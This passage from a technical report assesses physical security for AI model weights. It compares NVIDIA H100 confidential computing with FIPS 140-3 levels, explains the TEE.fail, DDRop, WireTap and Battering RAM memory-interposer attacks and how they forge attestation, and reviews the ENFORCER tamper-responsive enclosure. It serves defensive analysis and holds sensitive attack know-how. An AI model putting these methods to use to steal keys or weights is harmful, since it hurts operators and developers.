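| Memory scrubbing | Overwrites data left in memory | Reset, or a command from the driver |

Where a protection has a trigger, that trigger is software or a reset, not a physical sensor. These protections mainly protect against an operator who installs malicious firmware, connects a debugger or assigns the GPU to another customer before its memory is cleared.

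Confidential mode appears to restrict the host's access to the GPU's control registers fairly well. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that tried to read about 4.2 million register locations from the host. Roughly 8% returned a value with confidential mode off, but only 1,042 locations did with it on. The researchers could not tell what all of these contained and asked NVIDIA to explain why they need to stay readable.

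The H100 differs most clearly from an HSM in how its identity key is protected. Opening an IBM HSM destroys the key that proves its identity. The H100 stores its key in fuses, which keep their values without power, and NVIDIA describes no mechanism for erasing it. If someone adds a wire to the circuit board during shipping, the GPU can still produce a valid attestation report.

The report contains up to 64 measurements of things like firmware and configuration, which the customer's software compares with values that NVIDIA publishes. This comparison can reveal old or modified firmware. NVIDIA's white papers also suggest that customers can detect any meaningful modification of the hardware on its way to the data centre, but attestation alone doesn't support this for changes outside the chip.

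NVIDIA can revoke the certificate of a compromised GPU, and its verification software checks online for revoked certificates. Revocation, like a broken seal on a bank's HSM, helps only after somebody discovers the problem. Nertney warns that a verifier on an isolated network may rely on an outdated revocation list.

### How the H100 compares with FIPS Levels 3 and 4

The next table compares the H100's documented features with the physical security requirements of FIPS 140-3. It treats the package as the enclosure, which favours NVIDIA because the circuit board, NVLink connections and CPU memory are outside it.

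| Requirement | Level 3 | Level 4 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Strong enclosure or coating | Same | Package that is hard to open without damage |
| Tamper detection | At removable covers and doors | Across the whole enclosure | No sensor documented |
| Response | Immediate erasure of unprotected secrets | Same | Erases keys and memory on reset, but not in response to tampering |
| Probing | Resistance to probing through openings | Same | Sealed package leaves few obvious openings |
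| Abnormal voltage and temperature | Protective circuits or laboratory testing | Protective circuits | No security response documented |
| Fault induction | No requirement | Protection required | No protection claimed in the white papers |

The H100 may be closer to Level 3 than it appears in the table. A sealed package has no removable covers or doors to monitor, and its manufacturer could meet the voltage and temperature requirements through laboratory testing. A GPU package could therefore reach physical Level 3 in principle without a tamper sensor, but not Level 4.

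The H100 has a FIPS 140-3 certificate. Corsec, the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the validation, gives the overall level as 2 and the certificate number as 5446 in its announcement, *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. The H100's physical security rating must therefore be at least 2, but a higher rating is unconfirmed. The physical requirements for Level 2 can be met without a sensor.

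The process can be slow. The H100's entry in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, a copy of NIST's list of modules under test, dates from February 2024. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026) shows that a newer NVIDIA part, the Vera PSC Cryptographic Module, moved from "Pending Review" to "Review" in September 2026 and was still under review in early November. Vera is the CPU that NVIDIA pairs with its Rubin GPUs. The entry doesn't give a security level, and the module's name suggests that the certificate will cover a security component within the processor, not a whole server.

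### Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware at close to the connection's full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum. Software support came later. In August 2025, NVIDIA's software still supported only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, according to its release notes. A user later reported in the thread that eight B200 GPUs, a Blackwell model, were working with full NVLink encryption under driver version 590.

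NVIDIA also designed Blackwell to encrypt the PCIe connection in hardware, which would remove the need for a bounce buffer. Gu and colleagues found that driver 590 still used the buffer on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for the hardware encryption only in February 2026. An interposer should capture ciphertext with either method, but the bounce buffer leaves more for software to encrypt correctly, as the readable metadata on the H100 shows.

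Rubin extends the protected area to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a single security domain that includes the connections between them. VentureBeat reports that the system "encrypts every bus". If so, an attacker who tapped a cable between two GPUs would capture only encrypted data, an improvement over Hopper's Protected PCIe mode.

It is less clear whether Rubin encrypts HBM. NVIDIA says that the system protects memory, but this could mean access control, which is how the H100 protects its memory. "Every bus" could include the wires between a GPU and its HBM, but VentureBeat mentions only the GPUs, the CPUs and NVLink. NVIDIA's descriptions of Blackwell and Rubin do not mention a sensor that detects tampering and erases keys.

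NVIDIA now markets confidential computing directly to companies that build frontier models. One option, Confidential Bare Metal, gives the model's owner control of a dedicated machine and keeps the infrastructure provider "outside the trusted boundary". The provider may still own the building and employ the technicians who service the machine. Physical attacks therefore matter more, because an untrusted party may have access to the hardware for years.

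AMD's and Google's AI accelerators also keep HBM inside the package, so they face the same problem. According to VentureBeat, AMD's Helios rack emphasises open standards more, whereas NVIDIA builds confidential computing into every component. AMD already makes programmable chips that monitor for tampering and respond to it, such as its Versal family. Google runs many of its accelerators, called TPUs, in its own data centres, where it is both the chip designer and the server operator. It remains unconfirmed whether either company encrypts HBM or connects a tamper sensor to key erasure on its AI accelerators.

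### How long it takes to erase the weights

If an accelerator with unencrypted HBM had a tamper sensor, it would have to overwrite all of that memory to be sure of removing the weights. This would take at least the memory's capacity divided by the chip's write speed.

The H100 has 80 GB of HBM in its package, according to NVIDIA, and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s in its main server version. Overwriting all of the memory at that rate would take about 24 milliseconds (80 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s). A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM across 72 GPUs, by NVIDIA's figures, or about 288 GB each. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* gives Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s, so each GPU would need about 13 milliseconds. SemiAnalysis expected the first units to run closer to 20 TB/s, which would mean about 14 milliseconds. If all 72 GPUs erased their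 memory at once, the whole rack would take no longer than one GPU.

These times assume that the chip writes at full speed throughout. The H100's existing scrubbing process would probably be slower, because it divides large areas into chunks and checks a signed command for each one. A tamper-responsive design would need a simpler method that works without the driver.

Even so, an H100 would clear its memory before a drill could reach it, though not before a shaped charge could. A drill advancing one millimetre per second would move only 0.024 millimetres in that time.

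Losing power is the more likely problem. The GPU can overwrite its memory only while it has power and is working properly, and a thief may start by unplugging it. At 700 watts, an H100 would use about 17 joules in 24 milliseconds. Capacitors inside the enclosure could store that much, but they would have to sit close to the GPU so that the thief could not easily cut the connection. They would not help if the GPU had crashed.

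If the overwrite doesn't finish, the data will still fade, but not at once. HBM is a form of dynamic memory, which stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip normally refreshes every cell many times a second. Most cells hold their charge for much longer than the interval between refreshes, so some data can survive a power cut, especially in a cooled chip. Engineers call this effect data remanence.

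In a cold boot attack, the attacker exploits remanence by restarting the machine quickly or by moving a chilled memory module to another computer. HBM is a harder target because the attacker can't unplug it from the package. They could try to read it through the GPU after a restart, but during a reset the H100 locks its memory until it has scrubbed it. Nertney describes this lock as a defence against cold boot attacks. If the lock also works after a full loss of power, the attacker would have to bypass it, or open the package and connect to the HBM before the data faded.

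Encrypting HBM would make erasure much simpler. The GPU would encrypt data on its way to memory and decrypt it on the way back, using a key that never left the GPU die. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so the chip could overwrite it in well under a microsecond with very little energy. Any data left in HBM would then be unreadable, like the encrypted flash memory in an IBM card after a hard tamper.

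The main difficulty is encrypting data fast enough to match the memory's bandwidth. A typical high-speed AES circuit can process 16 bytes per clock cycle, or about 27 GB/s at 1.7 GHz. Matching an H100's memory bandwidth would take more than 120 such circuits, and matching Rubin's would take about 800. The circuits would use some additional power and slightly delay memory accesses. Detecting changes to the stored data as well would require extra memory for authentication tags.

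Some unencrypted data would remain on the GPU die, because the chip has to decrypt weights before it can use them. The H100 has 50 MB of on-chip cache, which it could clear far more quickly than 80 GB of HBM. The die could also hold the encryption key in memory that needs constant power, and overwrite the key at the first sign of a power cut. Unplugging the server would then make the weights in HBM unreadable, even without a battery or a mesh. But if an attacker opened the server while keeping it running, the key would remain in place unless a sensor triggered its erasure.

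## Memory interposers: what cheap physical attacks on AI servers have achieved

NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on the server's CPU to protect the virtual machine that sends data to the GPU. In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers defeated this kind of CPU protection with four attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop, which all placed hardware between a processor and its memory. The equipment was cheap, and none of the attacks required opening a GPU.

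The attacks targeted three technologies. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a selected part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, and NVIDIA's confidential mode works with either. SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all encrypt data before it leaves the CPU for the memory modules, so an interposer captures only ciphertext. The attacks got around the encryption without breaking the cipher.

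### Repeated ciphertext and stale data

Server CPUs encrypt memory deterministically. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the ciphertext depends only on the data, the key and the physical address. If the CPU writes the same value to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext both times. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the ciphertext but can see that the same value was written again.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is enough to steal a key. To sign a message, some programs fill a table with precomputed values, then work through a secret number a few bits at a time, using those bits to choose which table entry to read next. An attacker who has recorded the ciphertext of every entry can recognise each one when the program reads it, and so learn the bits. With four bits at a time, for example, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit number takes 64 lookups.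 The attacker can then calculate the private key from the secret number and the finished signature.

Intel's older version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted this because its encryption changed with every write. To vary the encryption, a CPU has to keep a record for each block of memory, and the overhead grows with the amount of memory. Intel has discontinued this version, partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor*. Chuang and colleagues say the newer design let Intel increase encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

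The newer memory encryption also lacks freshness, so the CPU can't check whether the data it reads is the latest version. If an attacker puts back an old ciphertext, or stops a new one from reaching the memory, the CPU decrypts the old data without an error. NVIDIA prevents this on the PCIe connection with a counter that changes with every message, but the server CPUs in these attacks have no equivalent for their memory.

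### Four attacks in two years

A team at KU Leuven in Belgium developed Battering RAM, an attack using an interposer that the team says costs less than 50 euros. The interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker who controls the server's software can use one address to copy or replace ciphertext that belongs to the other. The team also used duplicate addresses in its 2024 BadRAM attack, which Intel and AMD addressed with software fixes. But a check for duplicates when the server starts doesn't detect Battering RAM, because the attacker can activate the interposer later.

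WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads memory traffic without changing the data. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they used second-hand electronics to slow down and record the traffic. They extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Someone with that key can produce a valid attestation for an SGX enclave that doesn't exist.

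Battering RAM and WireTap both worked on DDR4, an older generation of server memory. With TEE.fail, the WireTap group extended its method to DDR5, which current servers use. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for tapping a memory bus at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000, again with second-hand parts. Their equipment could monitor only one memory channel, while an Intel server needs at least 16 to run TDX. But they controlled the operating system, so they could place the data they wanted on that channel.

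TEE.fail extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. SGX and TDX both depend on this key, so stealing it undermines both. AMD's latest server CPUs have a feature that stops the host's software from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext, but an interposer can still read it from the memory bus. TEE.fail used this to extract signing keys from a program inside an AMD virtual machine.

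In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed an interposer that interferes with memory traffic instead of observing it. The device silently discards data that the CPU tries to write, so the old contents stay in place. The parts cost $159 per device when bought for ten devices, excluding labour and development. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which somebody might notice. DDRop runs at normal speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes and do everything else through software.

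On TDX, the researchers used DDRop to corrupt the tables that control which memory each virtual machine can reach. When the CPU sent a write to blank a new page of these tables, the interposer discarded it, so entries that the attacker had prepared earlier remained. The attacker's own virtual machine could then reach any location in the server's memory. The researchers used this access to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, in which the host can read its memory unencrypted. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Afterwards the researchers restored the original settings, and the victim's attestation status never changed.

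TDX has a stronger, non-default integrity mode that would prevent this attack on another customer. An attacker could still forge the attestation of their own virtual machine, because the CPU encrypts that machine's records under a key the attacker is entitled to use.

| Attack | Target | Cost of equipment | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Access to protected data |
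| WireTap | SGX, with DDR4 | Second-hand electronics | 45 minutes to extract the key | Stolen attestation key |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Recording equipment connected during the attack | Stolen attestation and signing keys |
| DDRop | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Minutes to install, then software only | On TDX, readable memory and forged attestation |

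### How TEE.fail reached GPU workloads

Before sending weights to a rented GPU, a careful developer checks two attestation reports. The CPU's report should show that the virtual machine is genuine and runs the expected software, and the other report should show that the GPU is a real NVIDIA product in confidential mode.

Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's report with the Intel key they had stolen. The GPU's report was not bound to a particular virtual machine, so instead of forging one, they could take a valid report from a different computer and present it as their own.

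They tried this on two applications built with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software inside TDX. One application hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. A deceived developer would send its weights to an ordinary virtual machine, where the operator could copy them despite the GPU's own protections.

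If NVIDIA bound each GPU report to a virtual machine, an attacker could no longer use a report from a GPU elsewhere. But the developer's weights would still pass through the virtual machine on their way to the GPU, so an attacker with a stolen CPU key could attach a genuine GPU to an unprotected virtual machine and copy the weights there. Intel (2026) describes an attestation service that checks the CPU and an H100 or B200 in one procedure. It probably has the same limitation, because a report signed with a stolen key would still carry a valid signature.

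DDRop suggests a more direct route, because a host that can read a genuine virtual machine's memory can probably read weights on their way to the GPU. This is an inference from the attack on TDX, since the DDRop project page describes no test with a GPU.

### What the vendors and researchers say

Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside the scope of what their products protect against. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position on physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. SecurityWeek reports that both companies took this view of all three attacks from 2025.

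The researchers also informed NVIDIA, and CyberInsider reports that all three companies acknowledged the findings. NVIDIA's white papers treat attacks by interposers on DDR memory as in scope but rely on the CPU to stop them, and the CPU's manufacturer says that the CPU isn't designed to do so. A customer who read only NVIDIA's papers could easily believe that the whole server resists such an attack.

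Chuang and colleagues object that the vendors expect the operator to provide physical security, when many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues similarly point out that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. The vendors have published the exclusion, but not where most customers would see it. AMD's notice, for instance, refers readers to a table in a technical paper.

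TEEs still protect against remote attackers and malicious software on the host. But vendors can't fix the CPUs they have already sold. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change how the memory encryption works, and *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for new hardware.

Some operators have turned to proving where their servers are. Secret Labs, whose blockchain network was affected by TEE.fail, called physical access "essentially impossible in our cloud environments". It launched Proof of Cloud with Phala and several other companies. Members of the scheme check that one another's servers are in data centres that prevent physical access. Attestation covers the software on a machine, but customers need separate evidence of who has physical custody of it. The scheme addresses this gap, which *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of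 permissionless TEEs*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum, also identifies.

Location protects well against a hobbyist with a server at home, but less well against the attackers that De Meulemeester and colleagues list. These include technicians with access to the racks, people who tamper with parts in transit and governments that compel access, all of whom may worry an AI developer.

### Whether an enclosure would have stopped them

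Someone has to open the server to install any of the four interposers. A chassis switch would log this but probably wouldn't stop any of the attacks. The attackers already control the server's software and may be able to delete the log entry. Even if they can't, a technician can explain it as routine maintenance.

A Level 3 cover would respond if somebody lifted it, so the attacker would have to cut through a wall of the enclosure instead. The hole would have to be large, because a standard server memory module is about 13 cm long and the attacker would have to pull it out and refit it with the interposer underneath. The work involved would stop a technician on a short visit, but perhaps not a laboratory that had taken the server away. A Level 4 envelope should also detect the cut.

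If an enclosure responds to tampering only by clearing the memory, an attacker can install an interposer while the server is switched off, with no weights in memory, and wait for the developer to load them again. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to destroy a key that the server needs to prove its identity, as IBM's cards do, and the developer would have to check that the server still has that key before sending the weights. The CPU's attestation key can't serve this purpose, because opening the case doesn't erase it.

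Some of the attacks don't involve the developer's server. The next table covers the case where that server is in an enclosure and the attacker also owns an ordinary server.

| Attack | Where it has to run | Chassis switch | Level 3 cover | Level 4 envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, to reach protected data | Developer's server | Not stopped | Stopped, unless the attacker cuts through a wall | Stopped |
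| WireTap, to steal an attestation key | Any server with a suitable CPU | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| TEE.fail, to steal an attestation key | Any server with a suitable CPU | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| TEE.fail, to steal a key from a running program | Developer's server | Not stopped | Stopped, unless the attacker cuts through a wall | Stopped |
| DDRop, to read another virtual machine | Developer's server | Not stopped | Stopped, unless the attacker cuts through a wall | Stopped |
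| DDRop, to forge attestation | Attacker's own server | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

An attacker can steal a key from a server they bought, then use it to impersonate a trustworthy machine. An enclosure protects against this only if the developer refuses to send weights to any server without one. Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of approved CPUs in physically secure locations. If every CPU on such a list sat inside a sealed server, a key stolen from any other machine would be useless.

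An envelope also can't detect an interposer that someone fitted before the factory sealed the server. Whoever assembles the server would have to inspect the memory modules first, or buy them from a supplier that the developer trusts.

An enclosure also would not prevent the theft of keys through software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors without physical access. This is another reason to give a sealed server an identity key separate from the CPU's.

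### Attacks inside the GPU package

Much less is publicly known about attacks inside an accelerator's package. No one appears to have published an attack that opens a running data-centre GPU and reads weights from its HBM. Gu and colleagues judged such an attack impractical based on the package's design, but didn't try it.

Chuang and colleagues carried out a physical attack on DDR5 with a soldering iron and second-hand parts. Companies that relied on TEEs had often argued that such attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. The result is a reason for some caution, although HBM is still a much harder target because it has no socket.

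An attacker who reached an H100's unencrypted HBM might not need to tap all 5,120 data wires at once. The GPU reads the same weights repeatedly while answering questions, so the attacker could in principle record a few wires at a time and combine the recordings. Nobody appears to have shown that this works.

Fault injection might not require opening the package, because the GPU draws its power through the circuit board. Possible targets include the firmware check and the firewall around the GPU's memory. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated such an attack against the confidential mode of an H100 or its successors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that attacks on memory generally require less of the attacker than fault injection, which may be why researchers have concentrated on memory.

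The closest recent result is GPUThor, a Rowhammer attack. In Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of memory so intensively that bits flip in neighbouring rows. According to OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, GPUThor can flip enough bits to overwhelm the GPU's error correction, which had stopped two earlier attacks. Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, reports that it affects NVIDIA's workstation GPUs. These typically use separate memory chips on the circuit board instead of HBM. GPUThor also runs entirely as software, so it is little evidence of how well a package would resist a probe, and a tamper sensor would not detect it.

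The lack of published attacks on the GPU package is weak evidence that it is secure. Opening the package risks damaging an expensive GPU, and attackers have had little reason to try while they could go through the CPU's memory for less than $1,000. If CPU manufacturers close that route, the package will become a more attractive target.

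## The ENFORCER: a whole server inside a Level 4 enclosure

To stop a memory interposer, an enclosure would have to surround the whole server board and destroy an identity key if somebody broke in. The ENFORCER R1, built by the Brooklyn company Private Machines, does both. It can hold an ordinary server motherboard, and NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) describes it as providing "a physically secure, Level 4 enclosure". According to CyberSecTools' product directory entry *Private Machines ENFORCER*, the company first developed the ENFORCER for the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. A larger server, the SRX1, holds several R1 units.

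The R1's certificate is valid only while the motherboard stays switched off, so it is limited evidence that certified tamper response can protect a server as well as a card.

### The membrane and the microcontroller

The motherboard sits in an inner metal box. A tamper-sensitive membrane completely wraps this box, and an outer metal box surrounds both. A MAX32550, a commercial microcontroller, monitors the membrane and stores the module's keys. Private Machines' *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* calls this chip the Security Anchor.

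The microcontroller constantly sends a random signal through the membrane and checks what comes back. If a drill breaks the membrane, the returned signal no longer matches and the microcontroller erases its keys. An attacker can't defeat this check by replaying a recorded signal, because the signal keeps changing. But the random signal doesn't prevent bridging, the technique that threatened IBM's early wire meshes, because a wire connected around the planned hole would carry a random signal just as well as a fixed one. The membrane's conductors therefore still have to be hard to find and connect to.

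The same chip senses voltage and temperature. Tests showed that the module doesn't expose its keys when the temperature or battery voltage leaves the normal range. The chip also has its own protective shield, so an attacker who got past the membrane could still trigger the erasure by probing the silicon.

The battery is outside the module, so the owner should be able to replace it without disturbing the membrane. A warning light comes on when the battery drops below 3.0 volts. A thief can also disconnect the battery, but the key memory needs constant power, so doing this to an unplugged unit should destroy the keys.

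As in IBM's cards, erasing one key makes the encrypted data unreadable. The microcontroller keeps this 256-bit key in a special register that its own firmware can't read. The key encrypts the battery-backed memory, which holds another key that encrypts the flash memory. On a tamper alarm, the microcontroller erases the first key and clears any working memory that may contain secrets.

According to the security policy, erasure takes less than one microsecond if the microcontroller's processor is off and 300 microseconds if it is on. Either is fast enough against a drill, but the jet from a shaped charge could travel more than a metre in 300 microseconds. A unit in storage might therefore erase its key before the jet arrived, while a running unit probably would not.

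After an alarm, the module restarts and provides only a status report. Private Machines will not reinitialise a tampered unit. If someone else managed to, the unit would lack the manufacturer's signed certificates, so customers could tell that it was no longer in its original state.

Owners can also erase the module deliberately by cutting a wire loop or removing a jumper on the outside, and the factory can then reactivate it. This would be useful for an AI server, whose owner may want to clear it before moving it or returning it for repair. A false alarm from the membrane would still permanently disable the unit.

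### Why the certified server has to stay off

The motherboard, memory and drives make up what Private Machines calls the Compute Engine. They sit inside the cryptographic boundary, but the company excluded them from FIPS 140-2 requirements. The standard allowed this if the manufacturer could explain why the excluded parts did not affect the module's security. That is hard to show for a general-purpose computer that runs whatever its owner installs, but much easier if the computer is off. This is probably why the policy requires the Compute Engine to stay off for as long as the module is certified.

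According to the policy, turning on the board "permanently and irreversibly invalidates the FIPS certificate" for that unit. The microcontroller records the event with a flag that nobody can reset, and a status light turns blue. Turning on the board also erases most of the module's keys, including the one that encrypts the customer's stored keys. The command to turn it on requires no authentication, so anyone who can reach the module's serial connection can void the certificate and wipe those keys.

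With the board off, the R1 is a key manager. It can create, store and use cryptographic keys for other computers over an encrypted serial connection, with about 800 kilobytes of storage for the keys. The policy allows Private Machines to leave the inner box empty, so a certified R1 doesn't need to contain a server.

The marketing gives a different impression. HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a page in the software company's partner directory, calls the SRX1 the first FIPS 140-2 Level 4 "certified cloud-ready server". HashiCorp makes Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys. The page advertises two ways of combining the products:

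- The ENFORCER can supply the key that Vault needs to unlock its stored secrets. The R1 could in principle do this as a certified key manager, with its own board off.
- Vault can run inside the ENFORCER, in what the page calls a certified environment. This requires the board to be on, so the R1 that runs Vault no longer has a valid certificate.

The description is accurate if "certified" refers to the enclosure and its key manager, which a laboratory tested at Level 4, but it would mislead a customer who thought the certificate covered a working server. The R1's certificate is also no longer current. sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1* gives its sunset date as 23 May 2026, four months before the deadline for the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates.

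### What still protects a running server

The membrane stays in place when the certificate is lost. According to the security policy, all services, including the tamper response, remain enabled after the board starts. The table shows what changes with the loss of the certificate.

| Feature | Board has never been on | After someone turns it on |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS certificate | Valid until its sunset date | Permanently void for that unit |
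| Membrane, sensors and key erasure | Active | Active, but outside the certificate |
| Customer's stored keys | Kept | Erased; the customer can create new ones |
| Key that proves the unit's identity | Kept | Kept |
| Status light in normal operation | Green | Blue |

The identity key is the most useful of these features for an AI developer. Private Machines generates it in the factory, and tampering destroys it. The microcontroller keeps the key when the board starts so that customers can still confirm where the unit came from. Before sending model weights, a developer could send the unit a random number and have it sign the number with this key. As with IBM's cards, a valid signature would be evidence that the unit is genuine and intact, which an H100 can't provide. An intact R1 should keep out the memory interposers that defeated Intel's and AMD's encryption, unless somebody fitted one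 before Private Machines closed the box.

A tamper alarm may not erase weights that are already in the server's memory. The erasure times apply to the microcontroller's secrets, not to the motherboard's memory, which can hold up to 256 GB. The alarm also restarts the module. If this cuts power to the motherboard for long enough, the data in its memory will fade, probably before an attacker can open both boxes. If power returns quickly, some of the weights may survive. A developer would want the alarm to cut the motherboard's power and keep it off.

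The drives are easier to protect. The owner can encrypt them and store the key in the microcontroller, so an alarm makes their contents unreadable. The R1 can hold up to 40 TB on five drives, enough for many copies of a large model.

Private Machines also filters the power to the motherboard to try to stop attackers from learning secrets through the power supply. According to the policy, the signal an attacker could observe is 100 to 350 decibels below the board's true power draw. A reduction of 100 decibels is a factor of ten billion in power, and 350 decibels is a factor of 10³⁵. The upper figure is far beyond what any instrument could measure, so it presumably comes from a calculation. The grounded inner box blocks most electromagnetic emissions.

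The certificate is weaker evidence for a running R1 than for one whose board is off, because Penumbra Security, the laboratory that tested the module, assessed it with the server producing no heat or electrical noise. A busy motherboard might cause false alarms by warming the sensors or disturbing the membrane's signal. Private Machines may have tested for this itself, but the certificate doesn't show how often a working server would disable itself by mistake.

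### The ENFORCER R2

Private Machines has submitted a successor, the ENFORCER R2, for validation under FIPS 140-3. Its public record consists mainly of entries on NIST's list of modules under review:

| Date | Status of the R2 |
|---|---|
| 7 September 2025 | Review Pending |
| 27 May 2026 | Pending Resubmission |
| Early September 2026 | Comment Resolution – Lab |
| 30 November 2026 | Not among the 172 modules shown |

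The first entry comes from sec-certs, which keeps copies of the list. The second is in its *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and the third is in a later copy with the same title. A module joins the list after a laboratory has finished testing it and recommended validation. "Comment Resolution – Lab" means the laboratory has to answer reviewers' comments, so the R2 had probably made some progress over the year. But NIST warns that a place on the list does not guarantee a certificate.

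NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) doesn't name the R2. NIST may have certified it, as happened with NVIDIA's H100, which was on the list in May and has since been certified and removed. Private Machines may also have withdrawn the R2, or it could be one of nine modules that the list counts but doesn't name. The R2's certification remains unconfirmed, but an entry in NIST's database of validated modules would confirm it.

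It is also unconfirmed whether the R2's computer can run without voiding a certificate. CyberSecTools' *Private Machines Inc* describes the R2 as an HSM with "full x86 compute capabilities" that Private Machines designed to meet Level 4. x86 is the processor family most servers use. Almost the same description would fit the R1, so it doesn't show that the rule has changed.

Private Machines could get a module with a running computer certified in two ways. It could exclude the board again, but it would have to convince NIST that nothing the board does can affect the key manager, and the certificate would still not cover the software that handles the customer's data. Or it could include the board, but the certificate would then have to cover the board's firmware and operating system. The R1 was exempt from the standard's operating system requirements because nobody can change the microcontroller's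 firmware after shipping, but that exemption would not apply to a server that runs the customer's own software.

IBM's cards come close to the second approach. They run an operating system and applications inside the certified boundary, but each certificate names particular firmware versions. AI developers change their software far more often than banks change the firmware in an HSM, so they might prefer a certified enclosure and key manager around a server that is excluded from the certification, provided the rules let them turn the server on. The R2's security policy would show whether Private Machines has achieved this.

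### How much power the enclosure has to handle

The R1's policy lists 33 compatible motherboards, all small Supermicro boards about 17 centimetres square, with low-power processors rated at about 9 to 100 watts. Four memory modules and five drives might add 50 watts, so the largest configuration would draw roughly 150 watts. The next table compares this with IBM's newest card and current AI hardware.

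| Equipment | Approximate maximum power |
|---|---|
| IBM 4770 | 23 W |
| ENFORCER R1 with its largest server board | 150 W |
| One NVIDIA B200 GPU | 1,000 W |
| Server with eight B200 GPUs | 14,000 W |

An eight-GPU server therefore produces nearly 100 times as much heat as the largest R1. The difference per square centimetre of enclosure is smaller, because a larger box has more surface through which heat can escape. If the R1's inner box measures 20 by 20 by 8 centimetres, each square centimetre of its surface would have to pass about 0.1 watts when the R1 produces 150 watts. An eight-GPU server the size of NVIDIA's own B200 system has a surface of about two square metres, so each square centimetre would have to pass about 0.7 watts.

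If the membrane were one millimetre thick and conducted heat like ordinary urethane, the temperature difference across it would be about 5°C for the R1 and 35°C for the GPU server. A membrane around a whole server therefore impedes heat much less than one wrapped tightly around a single accelerator. But these figures assume that the heat spreads evenly over every wall, whereas an ordinary GPU server relies on fans that blow air straight through the case.

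The R1 could protect a large model's weights, but it would run the model slowly. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit in its memory. If the model used all its parameters for every token (a word or part of one), the processor would have to read 100 GB per token. The fastest of the listed boards can read at most about 85 GB per second, so the model would produce less than one token per second. An H100's memory is about 40 times faster.

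A small accelerator would fit the R1's heat budget better than a B200. NVIDIA's L4, for example, has 24 GB of memory and draws at most 72 watts. But the R1's list of permitted components includes no GPU, so Private Machines would have to change the design to add one.

### Sealed and rugged computers with accelerators

Some manufacturers already put GPUs in closed metal cases for military and industrial customers. Stealth (2026) advertises a computer for AI processing in the field, with a small NVIDIA workstation GPU and an IP67 enclosure. The IP67 rating covers protection against dust and brief immersion in water, but not detection of someone removing the cover.

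Stealth also advertises a "Secure Hardware Root of Trust", which usually means a chip that holds keys and checks the computer's software at startup, much like secure boot on an H100. The product shows that a low-power GPU can work in a sealed case, but neither the case nor the root of trust provides tamper response.

Lenovo comes closer with a compact server for harsh environments, which it sells with "physical tamper protection", encrypted storage and an online service for managing keys. These features could let the server lock its drives when a sensor detects an intrusion. It's unclear from the sales description what the sensors cover, or whether an alarm erases keys or only blocks access to them. Lenovo also doesn't list an accelerator among the server's features.

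Defence suppliers are the most likely source of a product that combines the two. Mercury Systems, a US defence electronics company, sells rugged boards with NVIDIA GPUs and markets technology to protect military electronics from reverse engineering. It is unconfirmed whether any of its GPU boards erases secrets when opened.

A lack of public documents would be weak evidence that no such board exists. The US military wants sensitive equipment to resist tampering because an enemy may capture it, and contractors rarely publish how their protections work. An AI developer would probably need confidential documents to evaluate one of these products. It would also have to check whether the design could be scaled up, since a board for an aircraft or vehicle has much less power and cooling than a data-centre server.

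## Other ways to sense intrusion: foils, radio, rotating meshes and on-chip sensors

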